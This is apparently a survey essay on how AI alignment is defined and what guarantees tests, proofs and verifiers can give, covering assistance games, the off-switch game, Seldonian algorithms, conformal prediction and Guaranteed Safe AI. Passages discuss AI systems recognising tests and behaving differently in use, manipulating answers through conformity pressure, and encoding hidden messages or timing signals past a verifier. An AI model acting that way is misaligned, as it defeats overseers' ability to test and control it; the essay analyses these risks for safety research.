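Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can only observe a robot's actions, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, even in a small world. For example, a robot that chooses between a right and a wrong action by tossing a coin will pass a test of 20 actions about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score can't completely rule it out. The test will catch this robot almost every time, but one that errs once in a million actions will nearly always pass. The tester therefore has to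 settle for a statistical bound computed from samples.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways for a tester to pick the states in which to ask a black-box robot for its action. The most accurate method draws on research on teaching machines by example, and looks for the route that would reveal the most about the reward function. It was nearly perfect in random grid worlds, but it sometimes passed robots that should have failed.

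The human's values may also be implicit, since people can often say which of two outcomes they prefer without being able to write down a reward function. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues collected preferences between pairs of car journeys and built a test from them. When a computer simulated the human using a known reward function, the best tests classified every candidate robot correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. In a small pilot where real people supplied the preferences, accuracy was 72%.

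That is a big drop, though a pilot can't show how much of it a better method would recover. A test that misjudges more than a quarter of the robots would not be much use as a driving test. The perfect scores came from a setting in which the human's values were a reward function of the assumed form. Brown and colleagues call shared linear features their biggest assumption, but they argue that the features can be arbitrarily complicated, including ones learned by a neural network, and that a robot may be able to detect when it lacks a feature and ask about it. These points make the assumption easier to satisfy in a laboratory, but a tester still can't tell from them whether it holds for a particular robot.

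### The assistance game

A driver's test is for a robot that has already learned its values, whereas Stuart Russell's programme for "provably beneficial" AI is about how the robot should learn them. He wants a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what these are and learns about them from what people do. The formal version is the assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a definition of the value alignment problem.

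Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning corrects two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted a woman's reward function as its own would learn from watching her morning routine to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, the ordinary method assumes that she acts efficiently, as if she were alone, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may slow down and explain.

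In the assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which describes what the human values. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees the other's action. The robot never sees the reward directly, so it has to learn θ from the human's actions, and it has a reason to do so because they share the same reward.

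In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she gets 1.02. A robot that assumes she is an expert making what she likes best will infer that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gets 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 of immediate reward and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

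### What "provably" covers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove three main results. They reduce the search for the best pair of policies, one for each player, to a standard single-agent planning problem in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. They show that once the human has stopped teaching, the robot does best by acting as though θ were the average of its beliefs. They also use the office supplies example to show that behaving like an expert is sometimes not the best way to teach the robot.

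None of these theorems shows that the robot will come to do what the human wants. The paper ends by calling for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which it treats as still to be built. The set-up does imply an expected-value guarantee, which is that an optimal pair of policies gives the human at least as much reward as any other pair, averaged over the robot's prior. If the robot also has the option of doing nothing, and correctly predicts how she will act, its best response is at least as good for her on average as leaving her alone. That is a reasonable meaning for "beneficial", but it has the same weakness as Kosoy's subjective bound when the prior is wrong. The average can mislead even in the staples example, where the robot that makes 90 staples responds optimally to what it believes but has a regret of 4.1.

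The guarantee needs several assumptions about the human:

- She knows her own reward function, and it never changes.
- The robot's prior gives some probability to the true θ.
- She chooses her actions in the way that the robot expects.
- She is the only human whose values count.

For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best pair of policies is the one the human and the robot would choose if they could agree on a plan before the human learned θ. They acknowledge that carrying out this plan would mean programming both the human and the robot, which "is clearly infeasible in reality". Without such an agreement, each has to guess how the other will behave. The researchers also warn designers that a robot that assumes expert demonstrations gives its users a reason to stop providing them.

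They tested part of this in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the time, then the robot took over. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, simulated humans who took an instructive route left the robot with lower regret than those who went straight to the best spot and stayed there. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately rational, because a robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing and one that expected perfection couldn't tell many reward functions apart.

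Computation is another obstacle. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described these games as previously intractable and offered a faster way to solve them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applied the framework to a robot that a human might switch off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if she lets the robot go ahead only when the action is good, so the robot gains by letting her decide. But if she makes the wrong decision a fraction p of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, which falls below 2 once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that is sure the action is good gains nothing by waiting, even if she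 never errs. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because more uncertainty than necessary reduces the value it provides.

Russell's programme therefore connects alignment with proof, but the proofs are about what an ideal robot would do for an idealised human. Anyone who wants to know whether an actual robot is beneficial still has to show that its user resembles the human in the theorem.

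### Which values count

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical question of how to encode values in AI systems so that they "reliably do what they ought to do" from the normative question of which values to encode. He also distinguishes minimalist from maximalist conceptions of value alignment. Minimalist alignment means tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. Maximalist alignment means aligning it with the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the whole world. A system could therefore be safe and reliable but still far from what is best.

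A guarantee is much easier to imagine for the minimalist conception, because people who disagree about the good life can often agree that a particular outcome would be a catastrophe. The maximalist conception requires a specification of the best human values, and nobody has one. Gabriel thinks theorists' main task is to identify fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find that specification. Like Spizzirri, he doubts that observing people's behavior can settle which values a machine should follow, because someone must still decide whom it should learn from and whether to include people who behave badly.

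Gabriel questions whether engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in the values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, fits moral theories on which people should maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It fits rights less well, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would do more good overall. For example, a robot that reads the woman's diary may still be aligned to a tolerance ε of 1 if this lowers her reward by 0.8 under her own reward function. She might reasonably have wanted a guarantee that the robot would never read it.

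Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that "alignment" covers several concepts that differ in what people are aligning and in what they are aligning it to.

- Task reliability: an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned in so far as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible.
- Social judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society.
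- Takeover avoidance: a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The main worry is a future system, much more capable than people, that pursues aims of its own and escapes their control.

A recommender that keeps people clicking, as its designers wanted, may succeed on task reliability but fail on social judiciousness if its users become addicted or polarised. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is better for task reliability and probably for society, but someone worried about takeover may object that it is also more competent, and so better at deceiving its overseers if its aims are bad.

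A single reward function could give weight to reliable work, a healthy society and a low risk of takeover, and Brown and colleagues' definition would then apply to it. Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unify the three, since a measure that promotes one can set back another. This doesn't follow, because people can rank options even when their aims conflict, as they do when they want a holiday to be both cheap and long. When the aims conflict, someone has to choose the weights, and the choice is partly moral and partly a judgement about how likely a takeover is.

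Their distinction between positive and negative alignment matters more for guarantees. Positive alignment means having the properties that people want, and negative alignment means lacking the ones they don't. "It does only what we want" and "it does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but people check them over different ranges of behaviour. It is fairly easy to check whether a model solves a set of mathematics problems, but nobody can list all the ways in which it might go wrong. Social judiciousness and takeover avoidance are mainly negative, so guaranteeing them means covering a far wider range of behaviour than guaranteeing task reliability, which is mainly positive.

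Social judiciousness is harder still, because people have to align the system in its surroundings. A developer could test a chatbot for years without learning what happens when half a country uses it. Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish these concepts. An auditor might therefore check a model for demographic bias when the concern was whether it could copy itself, or the reverse, and truthfully report that it had passed an alignment audit.

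### Alignment as a score, a milestone or a process

Some definitions treat alignment as a matter of degree rather than dividing systems into aligned and unaligned. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) measure how far a norm, or rule for behaviour, promotes a value. They average the change in preference from each state to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1, across every path the world could follow under the norm. In their example, a car that always drives slowly scores 0 for safety, and one that drives fast when it is safe scores about −0.22.

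This score ranks the two rules sensibly but sets no threshold for acceptable behavior. Because it measures change, a car scores 0 whether it stays safe or stays wrecked throughout. For simplicity, Barez and Torr also treat all paths as equally likely, so a crash counts the same whether it happens on one trip in ten or one in a million. A guarantee based on the score would require a threshold and realistic probabilities.

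In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defined an achievement for humanity instead of a property of one system. Failure is a loss of control, in which AI systems gain power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they dominate the planet. Solving the problem takes four things:

- People avoid a loss of control.
- They get access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task.
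- They build superintelligent agents.
- They become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

People who never build such agents have avoided the problem. If they build them without disaster but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics, they have handled it.

Carlsmith doesn't specify the agents' motives, so a system that people keep safe partly by restricting its options could count as a solution. In his view, a solution needn't work for the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, or stay competitive with reckless developers. Nor must the agents share all the values that people would hold after ideal reflection. He also thinks that demanding permanent safety means trying to control the future too tightly.

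Carlsmith's definition doesn't require safety even for the next few decades. A company that got safe superintelligent help would have solved the problem even if it lost control of the world to a rival's AI the next day. Carlsmith accepts this because he wants to separate the technical task from what people do afterwards. The phrase "able to draw out safely" still implies some reliability, since nobody has that ability if the next use is likely to end in disaster. But he doesn't say how unlikely disaster has to be.

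*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) moves further from a fixed standard by defining value alignment as a continuing process between humans and autonomous agents. The process aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, within the cognitive limits of both, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing, and that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

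McKinlay and colleagues have good reason to define alignment as a continuous process, because values change over time and AI systems may help to change them. The assistance game rules out such change by fixing θ. A driver's test set only once would do the same, since a robot that passed on the woman's weights at 30 might fail on her weights at 60. But a conscientious process can fail to achieve anything. If a hospital and its software supplier meet every month to discuss patients' values, their work fits the definition even if the software never improves. A guarantee could cover the software until the next meeting, but someone would have to state the standard separately.

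### The definitions compared

In the table, a guarantee is "built in" if a system counts as aligned only when its results meet some standard, "optional" if someone could add such a standard, and "excluded" if results were deliberately left out of the definition. None of the definitions requires evidence, so "built in" refers only to the standard.

| Definition | What is aligned | To what | Guarantee |
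|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, intent alignment | What the system is trying to do | What its operator wants | Excluded |
| Zare; Spizzirri | The system's dispositions or commitments | Appropriate values, across changing contexts | Excluded for results; reliable dispositions are built in |
| Kosoy | The system's policy | The user's values | Built in: a bound on regret, averaged over a prior |
| Brown and colleagues | A robot's policy in one environment | One human's reward function | Built in: regret of at most ε from every state |
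| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A robot's policy, paired with a human's | The human's reward function, which the robot must infer | Built in: the best average reward, if the assumptions hold |
| Gabriel, minimalist | AI systems | Some plausible scheme of human values | Built in: no unsafe outcomes, with no stated failure rate |
| Gabriel, maximalist | AI systems | The best scheme of values for a society or the world | Built in, but without an agreed specification |
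| Jha and colleagues, task reliability | Behaviour that people can measure locally | The developer's intentions | Built in: any shortfall in competence counts against it |
| Jha and colleagues, social judiciousness | Systems in the settings where people use them | An outside moral or social standard | Built in: no contribution to harmful trends |
| Jha and colleagues, takeover avoidance | What a highly capable system optimises for | Targets that don't involve a takeover | Excluded: accidental harm doesn't count |
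| Barez and Torr | Norms that govern behaviour | Stated values | Optional: a score with no pass mark |
| Carlsmith | Superintelligent agents and people's ability to use them | Safe access to the main benefits | Built in for safety so far; excluded for later safety |
| McKinlay and colleagues | A continuing process between people and AI systems | Values that vary and change | Optional: one could cover a stage of the process |

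## Statistical guarantees from data and tests

Several of the definitions just compared set a standard for a system's results. The most direct way to find out whether a system meets such a standard is to try it many times and count the failures.

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit for large n is roughly

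p = 3/n

After ten thousand clean tests, the system could therefore still fail about 300 times in a million uses. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean tests. If a person spends a minute checking each answer, the checking takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a system with a clean run has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. A developer who tests a hundred systems that all fail slightly too often should expect nearly five of them to pass. If she releases one of those, her customers can't rely on the 95%, because every system she tested fails too often.

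The test can also fail good systems. The driver's test of Brown and colleagues limits two error rates, the rate at which misaligned robots pass and the rate at which aligned robots fail. The zero-failure bound limits only the rate at which bad systems pass. A system that fails once in two million uses fails half as often as a one-in-a-million standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. The developer could allow one failure, but would then need about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

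This bound is attractive because it requires no theory of how the system works or what goals it has. But it does require that the tests be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, that the system behave the same way in tests and in use, and that the tester be able to recognise failures.

### Learning from demonstrations

For many tasks, nobody can write down what counts as a failure. Abbeel and Ng (2004) say in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they can drive competently but don't believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. They instead assume that an expert demonstrates the task and that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. They want a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own weights.

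Their method doesn't need to find those weights. In the seaside example, the woman's favourite afternoon was an hour on the beach and an hour and a half in a museum. A robot that spends the same hours in the same places gets the same score as she does, whatever her weights are. If its hours are slightly off and the weights can't be too large, its score can only be slightly off. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gets close to the expert's features as follows:

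1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, work out the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

The designer can then pick an acceptable policy from the list, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each run, with odds calculated to match the expert's features. Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure stops after a limited number of rounds. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result scores within ε of the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

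m ≥ 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

Here k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With 10 features, γ at 0.9, δ at 5%, and ε at 1 on a scale where the total reward can't exceed 10, this comes to about 12,000 demonstrations.

This guarantee compares the robot with the expert, so a robot that learns from a reckless driver may be just as reckless. It also depends on the list of features. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of them, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state. This limit is reassuring only when that error is small. If the designer left out a feature for cyclists, the largest error is presumably in a state where the car hits a cyclist, and the limit could be too high to be reassuring.

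Twelve thousand demonstrations is far too many for some tasks, such as lifting a patient out of a hospital bed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), which gives this example, derives a bound from far less data by considering only the reward functions that could plausibly explain what the demonstrator did. The method samples many such reward functions at random, favouring those that explain the demonstrations best, and calculates the regret of the robot's policy under each one. It then reports a figure high enough to cover, say, 95% of the distribution of these regrets, with an allowance for the limited number of samples.

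They tested this on 200 random grid worlds, where the 95% version was a true upper limit in 98% of trials on average. An older theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match what theirs achieved with one. With a single demonstration, the older bound scored about 143 on their measure of looseness and theirs scored about 0.94. Regret in these worlds can't exceed 20, so the older bound didn't rule out any possible value.

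Brown and Niekum's bound is tighter than the older one because it assumes more. The older bound holds whatever the demonstrator's weights are, while theirs depends on a prior over reward functions, as Kosoy's subjective regret bound does, and on a setting for how much to trust the demonstrator. They tested demonstrations in which one action in five was random. When they chose a setting that assumed nearly perfect demonstrations, the bound was often lower than the true regret. More cautious settings gave accurate bounds, but Brown and Niekum left open how to choose the setting for a particular person.

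Brown and Niekum also used upper bounds on regret to rank three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. One policy never crashed, and another deliberately tried to hit other cars and averaged about 43 collisions. A simple worst-case bound was 5.51 for the safe policy and 4.11 for the one that tried to hit cars, because theLATTER spent its time in lanes more like the demonstrator's. A policy with a lower bound isn't necessarily better, since the bound only limits how bad the policy could be. Their bound ranked all three correctly, with 0.85 for the safe policy and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit cars.

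### Returning a system only if it passes

A bound is only useful if somebody acts on it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, built the decision into the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a small probability, δ. If a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns after training on data D, the algorithm must satisfy

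Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

In a typical design, the algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate solution and the rest to calculate an upper limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Keeping the test data separate avoids the problem of the developer with a hundred systems, because the algorithm can't search for a candidate that happens to do well on the test.

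The only random thing in this formula is the training data, so δ is the chance that the whole procedure produces an unacceptable solution, not the chance that an acceptable solution treats a particular person badly. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with roughly 95% probability, but a particular woman's prediction could still be far too low.

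They also trained a calculator for how much insulin someone with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, using a detailed simulator in place of patients. The constraint was that the new treatment must not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials and could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data.

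Returning "No Solution Found" is safe here because the patient can stay on the existing treatment. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges that an algorithm that always returned this result would count as Seldonian. The guarantee is therefore worth having only if the algorithm finds a useful solution reasonably often and there is an acceptable system to fall back on. A hospital usually has such a system, but a company whose product is the new model may not.

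Thomas and colleagues offer a way to enforce a standard that someone has already written down. They say their framework doesn't give machines human-like values or prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian design to language models. They used people's judgements about pairs of answers to train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then trained a language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a deliberately strict limit, and tested it on prompts they had held back.

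Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of their procedure returning a language model whose average cost exceeds the chosen threshold is at most δ. They assume that the test prompts are independent and that the average of their costs is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. They also assume that users' later prompts come from the same distribution. They warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

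Chittepu and colleagues checked the theorem with δ at 10%. In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. By the zero-failure formula, 30 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate, so this is nearly the smallest experiment that could have supported the claim. The trials also resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. In a second experiment, the researchers tried five increasingly strict cost thresholds, with one trial at each. Their method met all five, while the earlier method they built on, which has no safety test, missed the two strictest.

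The theorem limits only the average cost, so a model can pass while giving a few terrible answers if enough of its other answers are harmless. Passing requires an average cost below zero, but the zero point is arbitrary because the cost model learns only from comparisons. In its training formula, the probability of judging one answer more harmful than another depends on the difference between their costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the differences unchanged and fit the data equally well, but it could make a passing model fail. Chittepu and colleagues built on a method that addressed this with extra training terms, which pushed the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless ones down, but they chose to leave these terms out.

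### How many comparisons are enough

Chittepu and colleagues take the cost model as given in their theorem. Separate theory concerns how many comparisons a learner needs before its scores match a person's preferences. The simplest version extends the zero-failure bound.

Suppose a learner starts with N candidate scoring rules, one of which always agrees with the person. It asks her about n randomly chosen pairs of answers, and discards any rule that gets a pair wrong. A rule that disagrees with her on more than a fraction ε of all pairs survives with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any such rule survives is at most N times this, and falls to δ or below once

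n ≥ log(N/δ)/ε

With a million candidate rules, ε at 1% and δ at 5%, about 1,700 comparisons are enough. Starting with a billion rules adds only about 700 more. A learner that can choose its questions may need far fewer. If each question eliminated half of the remaining rules, twenty questions would reduce a million rules to one.

Real people are less consistent. If different people prefer different answers, or one person changes her mind, the learner can't discard a rule after a single disagreement. It has to estimate how often people prefer each answer. Estimating one frequency to within a percentage point takes about 9,600 judgements, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number, as it does in Abbeel and Ng's formula because of the square.

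A harder problem is that agreement on pairs doesn't limit regret. A scoring rule could rank 9,999 of 10,000 possible answers to a medical question exactly as a doctor would, but put the worst answer, a confidently worded fatal dose, at the top. It would disagree with the doctor on only the 0.02% of pairs that include that answer, yet a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would recommend the fatal dose every time.

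Accurate scores guarantee low regret only under a further assumption, such as that the comparisons include plenty of the answers the trained system will give. A developer can try to satisfy this assumption by collecting new comparisons as the system changes, but she can't check it in advance because she doesn't yet know which answers the system will favour.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a finished model without changing it. In a multiple-choice version, a developer takes questions with known answers and records how much probability the model gives to the right answer. The developer then sets a threshold that the right answer meets 90% of the time. For a new question, the system returns every answer that meets the threshold. This set provably contains the right answer with probability at least 90% if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that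 their order carries no information.

The theorem holds even for a bad model, because a bad model just returns larger sets. A set containing all four options always includes the right answer, but it is useless. The 90% is also an average over questions. If ten topics are equally common, a system can meet it by being right about nine and wrong about every question on the tenth, so someone who only asks about the tenth gets only wrong answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact coverage for each kind of case is generally impossible with finite samples, so researchers look for compromises. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adjusting the scores to suit each prompt. This improves coverage across different kinds of prompt, but the formal guarantee is still an average.

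For free text, where nobody can list the possible answers, developers use conformal methods to remove doubtful claims or to make the system abstain. The guarantee depends on a score that can detect errors in the text and on someone who can label the calibration examples correctly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes these as the bottleneck. Aggressive filtering also makes answers less useful.

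Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the same ideas to limit what a system does. They start with an old policy known to be safe and a new one that should perform better but might be unsafe. If the new policy would take an action five times as often as the old one, they give the old policy's results with that action five times the weight when estimating the new policy's risk. They then cap this ratio. A cap near zero reproduces the old policy, and a very high cap lets the new one act freely.

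Prinster and colleagues point out that a developer who estimates the risk at every cap and picks the highest one that looks safe tends to pick a cap whose risk she has underestimated. Their method starts with the most cautious caps and accepts a cap only if it and every more cautious cap checked meet the limit, with a conservative correction. They prove that the average loss then stays within the user's chosen tolerance, under conditions that include bounded losses and a calibration result that doesn't change too much when one data point changes.

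They tested the approach on medical question answering, on choosing which data to collect next, and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule tests, moderate risk limits could improve results because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that nobody could make. But the only evidence about harm is the old policy's record. If that policy never took some action, the ratio for that action is infinite and the cap rules it out, however good it might have been.

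### Changed conditions and attackers

All these guarantees apply to the distribution of cases from which the tests were drawn, and that distribution can change. Suppose a model always fails on one rare kind of request, which makes up one in 20,000 of the requests a developer samples for her tests. There is a 61% chance that none will appear among 10,000 tests, and if the model passes them all, the results will suggest a limit of 300 failures in a million uses. If a news story then raises the share of these requests to one in a hundred, the model will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

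She can allow for some change between testing and use by assuming that no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the tests, so her limit rises to 3,000 in a million. Prinster and colleagues control a similar ratio for the system's own actions, assuming the environment stays the same. But nobody can cap the ratio for users' requests, because an attacker who finds one request that fails can send it repeatedly.

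Conditions can also change while the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed each model the same questions with an invented conversation in which other participants all gave the same wrong answer. On average, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other participants all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

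In their illustration, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, which clears a threshold of 0.42. After the model reads the conversation, the right answer falls to 0.25 and the wrong one rises to 0.70, so the system returns only the wrong answer. Reweighting the calibration questions to match the new ones, the usual repair for changed conditions, doesn't help here because the questions are the same. The conformal theorem is still valid, but one of its assumptions doesn't hold here.

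Average coverage can hide an attack of this kind. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and considered an attacker who doesn't know the right answers. The attacker asks the system ordinary questions, finds the 10% on which it is least confident, and applies the pressure only to those. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which an operator might easily attribute to chance.

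They also tested a safeguard under which the system acts by itself only if exactly one answer clears the threshold, and otherwise asks a human. On questions where the pressure had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the combined system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time, and the largest single model, Qwen2.5-32B, did so 71% of the time. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% reduced the combined system's figure to 2%. But it also reduced the share of all questions asked under pressure that the system acted on by itself, from 9% to under 3%, so humans had to answer nearly all of them.

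### Recognised tests and proxies

A system that can tell when it is being tested causes a similar problem, since it can respond to the same request differently in a test and in use. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the results put no upper limit on its failure rate in use. If it recognises 99% of them, only the remaining 1% are informative. Ten thousand tests without a failure then give only as much evidence as 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 300 in a million to 30,000 in a million. To calculate this limit, the developer would need to know how many tests the system recognised, and she can't learn that from the passes. More tests of the same kind help only if the system doesn't recognise some of them.

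The bounds also apply only to failures that are measured. If graders miss half of all failures at random, the zero-failure limit doubles, and a developer who knows the graders' miss rate can correct for it. But if graders always miss one kind of failure, such as flattery they enjoy, no number of clean tests can put a bound on its rate.

Chittepu and colleagues measured harm with their cost model, so their guarantee covers the cost model's scores. They also had GPT-4 compare their Llama model's answers with the earlier method's on 100 new prompts. GPT-4 judged their model's answers more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, with ties in the rest. That is an improvement, but GPT-4's judgements are also a proxy for harm, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

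Even an accurate measure can leave out most of what matters. In the diabetes experiment, injecting no insulin would perfectly satisfy the constraint on low blood sugar but defeat the purpose of the treatment, which is to prevent high blood sugar. The algorithm optimizes for that purpose too, but without a guarantee.

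## Proofs relative to a model of the world

A bound from tests holds only if later use resembles the tests, but a proof can cover untested situations if someone has described them mathematically. For an AI system that acts on the world, this means describing the world as well as the system.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of approaches that work this way. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The comparison shows the value of theory, though engineers mostly used theory to make estimates and set safety margins, not to prove that a particular bridge would stand.

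### The three components

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a village. Under this approach, people need three things besides the system itself:

- A world model, which predicts how the river will respond to each way of opening the gates.
- A safety specification, such as "the river stays below the village's flood wall all year".
- A verifier, which works out how likely the system is to meet the specification if the model is right, and issues a certificate that others can check.

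Let π be the system's policy and m the world model. The specification is a function ψ that gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, in this case the probability that the river stays below the wall. The verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within an accepted range, say 0.999999 or more. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification, and that the public should ideally help decide which risks are acceptable.

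The model doesn't need a probability for everything. The engineers may know how often a gate motor fails but have no sensible way to estimate the probability of each amount of water a power station upstream might release. The model can then allow any release up to the station's maximum, and the verifier has to check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing the ways each person might behave and requiring the proof to cover every one. If the list includes too many behaviours, though, almost nothing will pass verification.

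A proof may be too long for anyone to read, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect closely, so even an AI system that nobody trusts could write the proof.

### The gatekeeper

The verifier can also act as a gatekeeper, so that no output of the AI system affects the world unless it passes the verifier's check. At the dam, the system might propose a gate schedule for the next six hours with a proof that the schedule is safe. If the proof fails the check, the schedule isn't used.

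This guarantee doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do. A system trying to flood the village would be misaligned by Christiano's definition, but the gatekeeper would still block any schedule it couldn't show to be safe.

A dam can't stop operating when a proof fails, so it also needs a simpler backup controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, describes a way to use one. The verifier checks only whether the backup could still bring the river back to a safe level if it took over a couple of steps from now. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens.

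A clever system might still do harm through its choice among safe schedules, for example by encoding a message in that choice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that fits the request. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the system might convey more through how long it takes to answer.

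### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, learned by machine (2) or fully audited by human experts (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws (4); no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
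| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that a black-box AI system interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts (4); AI-written rules that people have audited (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything that humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or ordinary tests (1–2) | Automated searches for failures (3–5), including some that would eventually cover every input (6–7) | A known limit on what the search has missed (8); a sound bound on the failure rate (9); a proof short enough for people to follow (10) |

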